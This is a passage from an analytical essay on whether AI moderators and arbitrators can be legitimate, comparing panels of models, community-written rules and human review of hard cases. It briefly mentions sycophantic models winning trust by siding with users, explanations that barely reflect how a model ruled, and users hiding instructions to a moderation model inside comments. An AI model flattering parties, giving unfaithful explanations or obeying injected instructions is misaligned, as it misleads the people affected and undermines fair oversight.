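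General opinion remains lukewarm. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), participants rated AI's recommendations an average of 2.92 out of 5 for being trustworthy, fair and unbiased. Their average agreement that the benefits of AI in legal mediation outweigh the risks was 3.28. Both scores are close to the midpoint of 3. Earlier studies asked different questions, so these figures can't show whether opinion has improved.

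For a master's thesis, *Legit or Not?*, Sanchez Velez (2025) ran an experiment with 164 people, who saw automated decisions by Dutch local government as less legitimate when the task was complex or no human supervised. The study is small, but it suggests that the older pattern has persisted even as models have improved.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2024 American study in which people were generally averse to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. Yalcin and colleagues suspect that algorithmic judges may do better in countries where people distrust the courts. Similarly, a member who thinks the moderators favour their friends may welcome a model even if those friends dislike it.

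Experiments with real stakes would be more informative than more stories. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) comes closer by having people act out a quarrel between a buyer and a seller, with a bonus for achieving the goals they said mattered most to them. When other researchers used the same scenario, about one pair in five failed to agree. Researchers could send those pairs to a human or a model for a binding ruling, then compare the reactions of people who actually lost. An EU-funded project listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, plans to study data from real disputes in France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel.

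### Does acceptance make a ruling legitimate?

People can accept an unfair procedure. Participants in the John Smith experiments gave higher ratings when the story said that outsiders could follow the algorithm's reasoning, though participants couldn't check whether this was true. A deployer might get the same benefit from a fluent explanation that barely reflects how the model reached its ruling. Sycophantic models also win people's trust by taking their side.

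A forum could raise its legitimacy ratings just by giving most members the rulings they want. Suppose, for simplicity, that every member either strongly agrees or strongly disagrees with each ruling. On Pan and colleagues' figures, an algorithm whose rulings pleased three-quarters of the members would then score about as well as an expert panel whose rulings pleased half. The algorithm could please that many by removing comments from an unpopular minority, in which case treating some members unfairly would raise its perceived legitimacy.

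People can also reject a fair procedure. If a model were as accurate as a human judge and gave John the same hearing, the lower rating would reflect a mistaken belief about the model. The forum might still decide to use a moderator, because a ruling doesn't settle a dispute if members defy it. That would be a sensible response to their distrust, but it would not show that the model's procedure was unfair.

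Judging a procedure by its results is sometimes reasonable. A member who sees a moderator remove an obviously friendly comment learns something about the moderator's judgment. This reasoning works less well for posts like those in Pan and colleagues' experiment, which they chose because people disagreed about them. One side could take a ruling on such a post as proof that the process was good, while the other took it as proof that the process was bad.

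To separate members' opinions of its procedure from their reactions to who won, a forum could ask both people in a dispute to rate the procedure after giving their accounts but before learning the ruling, and again afterwards. The first rating couldn't depend on the result. If losers' ratings fell sharply after the ruling and winners' ratings rose, the second ratings would mostly reflect who won. If both people gave low ratings the first time, the forum would have reason to examine the hearing itself, for example whether the model had asked how they knew each other.

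## Would a panel of models or rules written by the community be more legitimate?

If a forum's members don't trust one company's model to give them a fair hearing, the forum has options besides changing the model's questions. It can have several companies' models vote on each comment, let its members set the standard, or let a model decide only the easy comments and leave the rest to people. Each option would take some power away from the single vendor. The first would give it to other vendors, the second to the forum's members, and the third to the people who decide the harder comments.

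### Five models, one vote

The Kleros researchers, writing for Wolters Kluwer, recommend a "tribunal" of several models. Models cost so much less than arbitrators that a panel could have dozens of members. The researchers compare it to the popular courts of ancient Athens, which were hard to rig because hundreds of citizens, chosen by lot, heard each case. They expect a panel to average out each model's leanings and make the result more legitimate.

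The arithmetic behind this hope goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Suppose five judges each decide 80% of cases correctly and make their mistakes independently. All five will be right in 33% of cases, exactly four in 41% and exactly three in 20%, so the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If the five always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

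Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose all five judges get the same one case in ten wrong, and their other mistakes are independent. If each judge is right 80% of the time overall, the majority is right 89% of the time. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise that above 90%, because they would all get those same cases wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this limit for 67 models from 21 vendors. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. On tasks with checkable answers, combining models rarely beat using the single best one.

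Models' errors overlap more when they interpret ordinary sentences. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven vendors judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. If the models had made their errors independently, the panel should have been right about 94% of the time, given their individual error rates. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. In two further tests, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

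Kohli converts this overlap into a number of independent votes with the formula *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges count as 2.2 independent votes, and a thousand would count as only about 2.6.

Better models seem to share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the panel of three was worth 1.4 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared up to 349 models and found that the more accurate ones share more of their errors. The errors of human panelists usually overlap less. In *The Oracle's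 Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

Choosing models from different vendors helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) read models' judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they used a second method to read the judgments, that share rose slightly.

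Two models can make the same mistake by coincidence. Suppose each wrongly flags 20% of harmless comments. If their errors were independent, both would flag 4% of them. A correlation of 0.36 between their errors raises that to 9.8%, and one of 0.26 raises it to 8.2%. A forum would gain more by finding models that make fewer mistakes than by finding models whose mistakes are less correlated.

Weaker models can make a panel more independent, but they also add errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok by themselves.

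### Who picks the panel?

All these figures depend on an answer key. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT, Claude and Grok on 300 choices from a dataset of human preferences about safety. The three models matched the human labels 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 68% of the time. Where the majority differed from the labels, it may have been wrong, or there may have been good reasons to disagree with the people who wrote them.

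When a normative judgment is contested, it is unclear what being right 80% of the time would mean for a judge, so the promised 94% has no clear meaning either. The panel only combines its members' leanings. If three of its five models treat any slur as harmful and two allow slurs in friendly sentences, the panel will remove every reclaimed slur. If the forum replaces one of the three strict models with a lenient one, every reclaimed slur will stay up, so whoever chooses that model decides all these disputes in advance.

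A panel can also outvote a model that leans toward the weaker party. If ChatGPT and both versions of Claude had voted on the 99 Kleros claims, customers would have won between 4 and 7 of them, compared with 14 under the older version of Claude alone.

The Kleros researchers would combine panels with the other safeguards they propose, which are approved lists, version disclosure and the right to challenge a model. They leave open who would keep the list and who could bring a challenge. They also ask whether large panels might make challenges unnecessary. The measurements of shared errors suggest that they would not, because adding more votes does not remove a leaning that most models share.

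Whoever keeps the list should not depend on one side for money, and has to retest every new version before approving it. A challenge also needs a definition of balance, since a low win rate for customers doesn't prove bias. A party would have a better case if it could show that the model reads unclear contract terms in the company's favour where the law requires the opposite. Few customers could prepare such a challenge for a $60 claim, but a consumer organisation could do it once for all of them.

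A panel of five models protects against sudden changes by one vendor. If that vendor rewrites its model's instructions overnight, only one vote changes. But three models can agree on a result for three different reasons. If one votes to remove a comment for swearing, another for harassment and a third for being off topic, the member loses by three votes to two, although no reason has a majority. The forum would then have to choose which reason to give him.

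### Rules and labels from the community

If someone has to choose the values anyway, the forum's members could do it themselves, most simply by writing the policy prompt. Neumann and colleagues argue that this alone does not amount to self-government, for reasons beyond the vendor's power to override the prompt. A user can hide instructions to the model inside a comment. Some moderators keep their prompts secret so that people can't get around them, but this also prevents members from reading the rules that decide their cases. A model also can't take responsibility for a ruling, so Neumann and colleagues would use it only to assist people.

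The paper makes an argument rather than reporting a trial, and some of its points also apply to people. Human moderators also misread rules and keep private notes on how to apply them. But a member can ask a moderator what she thinks a rule means and hold her to that answer later.

Reddit is trying the idea on a large scale. Its Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post breaks the "intent" of a community's rules, and moderators choose whether it flags or removes posts, Horne (2026) reports in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*. After tests in more than 700 communities, Reddit opened the tool to all newly created ones in August 2026, according to Loupia (2026) in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*. A new community has few past decisions to guide the model, so the model's interpretation of the rules will matter most there. Moderators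 write these rules, so ordinary members may have no more say than before.

In a smaller study, *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people who run WhatsApp groups in India to draft rules with Meta's chatbot and react to mock-ups of AI moderation. Those who ran large, formal groups found the chatbot useful, partly because it suggested rules they had overlooked. Those who ran groups of friends or family mostly thought written rules were unnecessary or even harmful to their relationships. Many wanted members to have a say and objected to a tool that consulted only the person in charge. None of them put the rules into effect during the study, so it doesn't show how members would react to a ruling. The findings do suggest that a forum of old friends may not want any written rules about swearing.

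*Botender* (2025) let Discord communities design their own AI bots together for five days, using test cases to provoke discussion. Test cases help members work out what a rule means. They may all support "no insults" but disagree about whether it covers an affectionate swear word. Five days is too short to learn whether members will still support a rule after losing a dispute under it.

A community could instead choose whose labels count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that predicts how each individual rater in its training data would judge a new comment. A forum using it specifies the makeup of a twelve-person jury, for example half women and a quarter Black. The software draws 100 such juries from the raters, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of the 100 averages.

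Sixteen moderators from sites such as Discord and Reddit designed juries. On average, these juries contained 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of raters, and they reversed the standard classifier's ruling on about 14% of comments. Most of the changed rulings were on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed about these comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others. A forum can't get the same effect by changing the score at which the standard classifier rules against a comment.

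The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a ruling. A member could learn, for instance, that his comment would have stayed up if two more jurors had been women. Unlike a score of 0.93, this gives him something to dispute, namely the makeup of the jury.

But the jurors never read his comment or discuss it with each other. They come from an existing dataset, so they may know nothing about this forum unless its members rate comments themselves. Whoever chooses the jurors can still rig the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its decisions. They propose publishing the jury's make-up so that people can object to it.

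A community with a long record of moderators' decisions can train its own model on them. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) did this with small open-weight models for seven Reddit communities, using 10,000 comments from each. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best model for r/AskHistorians scored 77 at predicting removals, while GPT-4o scored 38 without this training. For r/changemyview, the scores were 92 and 75. The comments date from 2016 and 2017 and GPT-4o is now old, so a current model with good examples in its prompt might close much of this gap. A model trained on moderators' decisions will also repeat their habits, including any favours to friends.

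All these methods assume that the community can agree on a standard. When 21 people from the targeted groups judged reclaimed slurs, they barely agreed. A vote would not remove such disagreement, but it would at least give the losing members a democratic reason to comply. People outside the forum would have no such reason. For example, members could vote to allow cruel jokes about a neighbouring town whose residents had no say.

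### Sorting the easy from the hard

Huang's plan to leave hard cases to people depends on how well software can identify those cases. The software can predict when the forum's own moderators would disagree, instead of relying on a model's confidence or on disagreement among several models.

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that learns from a team's records how each moderator would probably rule on a new comment. When it expects them to disagree, it recommends a panel vote. In simulations with a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of comments to a panel made rulings almost as consistent as sending all of them. For an actual r/ChangeMyView rule, the system had to send 60%. A model may therefore be able to decide few cases alone when a rule depends heavily on interpretation.

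But disputed cases are not always hard. *The Gray Area* examined 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities. About one in seven belonged to a case in which moderators, human or automated, contradicted each other. Nearly half of these involved a bot, and some of the bots' mistakes were silly. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because "tren" was on a list meant to enforce a ban on transgender topics, a mistake that a language model could easily correct.

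The models struggled with cases that human moderators had disagreed about. The best model scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and 0.51 on disputed ones, where guessing would score about 0.5. Newer models may do better, but a higher score on disputed cases could just mean that the model is better at predicting whose decision was final.

Someone also has to decide how confident a model must be before it can act alone. On Wikipedia, the volunteers who run each language edition set this threshold for Automoderator, a tool that reverses an edit when the estimated probability of vandalism exceeds it. In an interview on archive.tw, Chris Albon recalled that Turkish Wikipedia uses about 0.985. If the estimates are accurate, no more than 15 in every 1,000 reversed edits should be legitimate. The project's plan, on Wikimedia Phabricator, set a target for people to respond to 90% of reports of mistaken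 reversals.

This works well for vandalism, because nearly everyone agrees on what it is and volunteers can remove whatever the tool misses. A company that pays its reviewers saves money on every case it calls easy, so it has a reason to set a lower threshold, and setting it alone would let the company decide who gets a hearing.

The greatest danger is a model that is confidently wrong, because nothing will prompt a person to review its mistake. Using several models reduces this danger but does not remove it. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and wrong on 29 of those. A forum that reviewed only split votes would have let all 29 stand. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small sample that GPT and Claude models were often highly confident about the wrong answers they shared.

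Gorbett and colleagues suggest a way to catch some of a model's errors without knowing the correct answers. They ask the model about a claim and its opposite, and if it accepts both, it must be wrong about one. A forum could ask separately whether a comment breaks the rule and whether the rule allows it, and send contradictory answers to a moderator. But a model that mistakes affection for abuse will probably do so consistently, answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so the check would miss the error.

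A forum that lets a model decide easy cases therefore still needs random checks and human appeals for them, however confident the model was.

### The three proposals compared

| Test | Panel of models | Community's own standard | Models for easy cases, people for hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Parties must accept the list and whoever keeps it | Strong if members vote, weak for outsiders | Members must accept the threshold as well as the rules |
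| Impartiality | Dilutes one vendor's bias but keeps shared ones | A majority can write rules against a minority | Moderators may know the parties |
| Fair and stable procedure | One vendor's update changes one vote | Members control the rules, but a vendor may still control the model | Only the cases marked hard get a proper hearing |
| Reasons | Models may agree for different reasons | The loser can read a rule that members wrote | A person can explain the hard rulings |
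| Contestability | A party can challenge a model if it has data on past rulings | Members can change the rule | Appeals reach a person, if the loser knows to appeal |
| Main cost | Testing every vendor's updates | Members' time | Moderators' time |

Of the three proposals, rules written by the community do the most to secure consent, which the other two mostly don't address. Human review does the most to give people reasons for a decision. A panel of models adds less legitimacy than its backers hope, and may be more useful for finding hard cases than for deciding them.

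Extra model votes are cheap. Chen's experiments, some of which used all 67 models, cost about $270. Moderators' time is the larger burden. Suppose a forum gets 1,000 flags a week. One moderator who spends 20 seconds on each needs about five and a half hours. If a model handles the easy cases and one moderator spends two minutes on each of the remaining one in seven, she needs a little under five hours. If three moderators review each of those harder cases, they need about 14 hours in total. Careful hearings can therefore take more time than the model saves, so a volunteer team may have to reserve them for appeals.

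The buyer of the late parcel and the seller, however, don't share a community that could write the rules. A consumer organisation and a trade association could agree on a refund rule and a list of tested models on their behalf. A model could then apply the rule when the delivery records are clear, and a person could decide the other cases.
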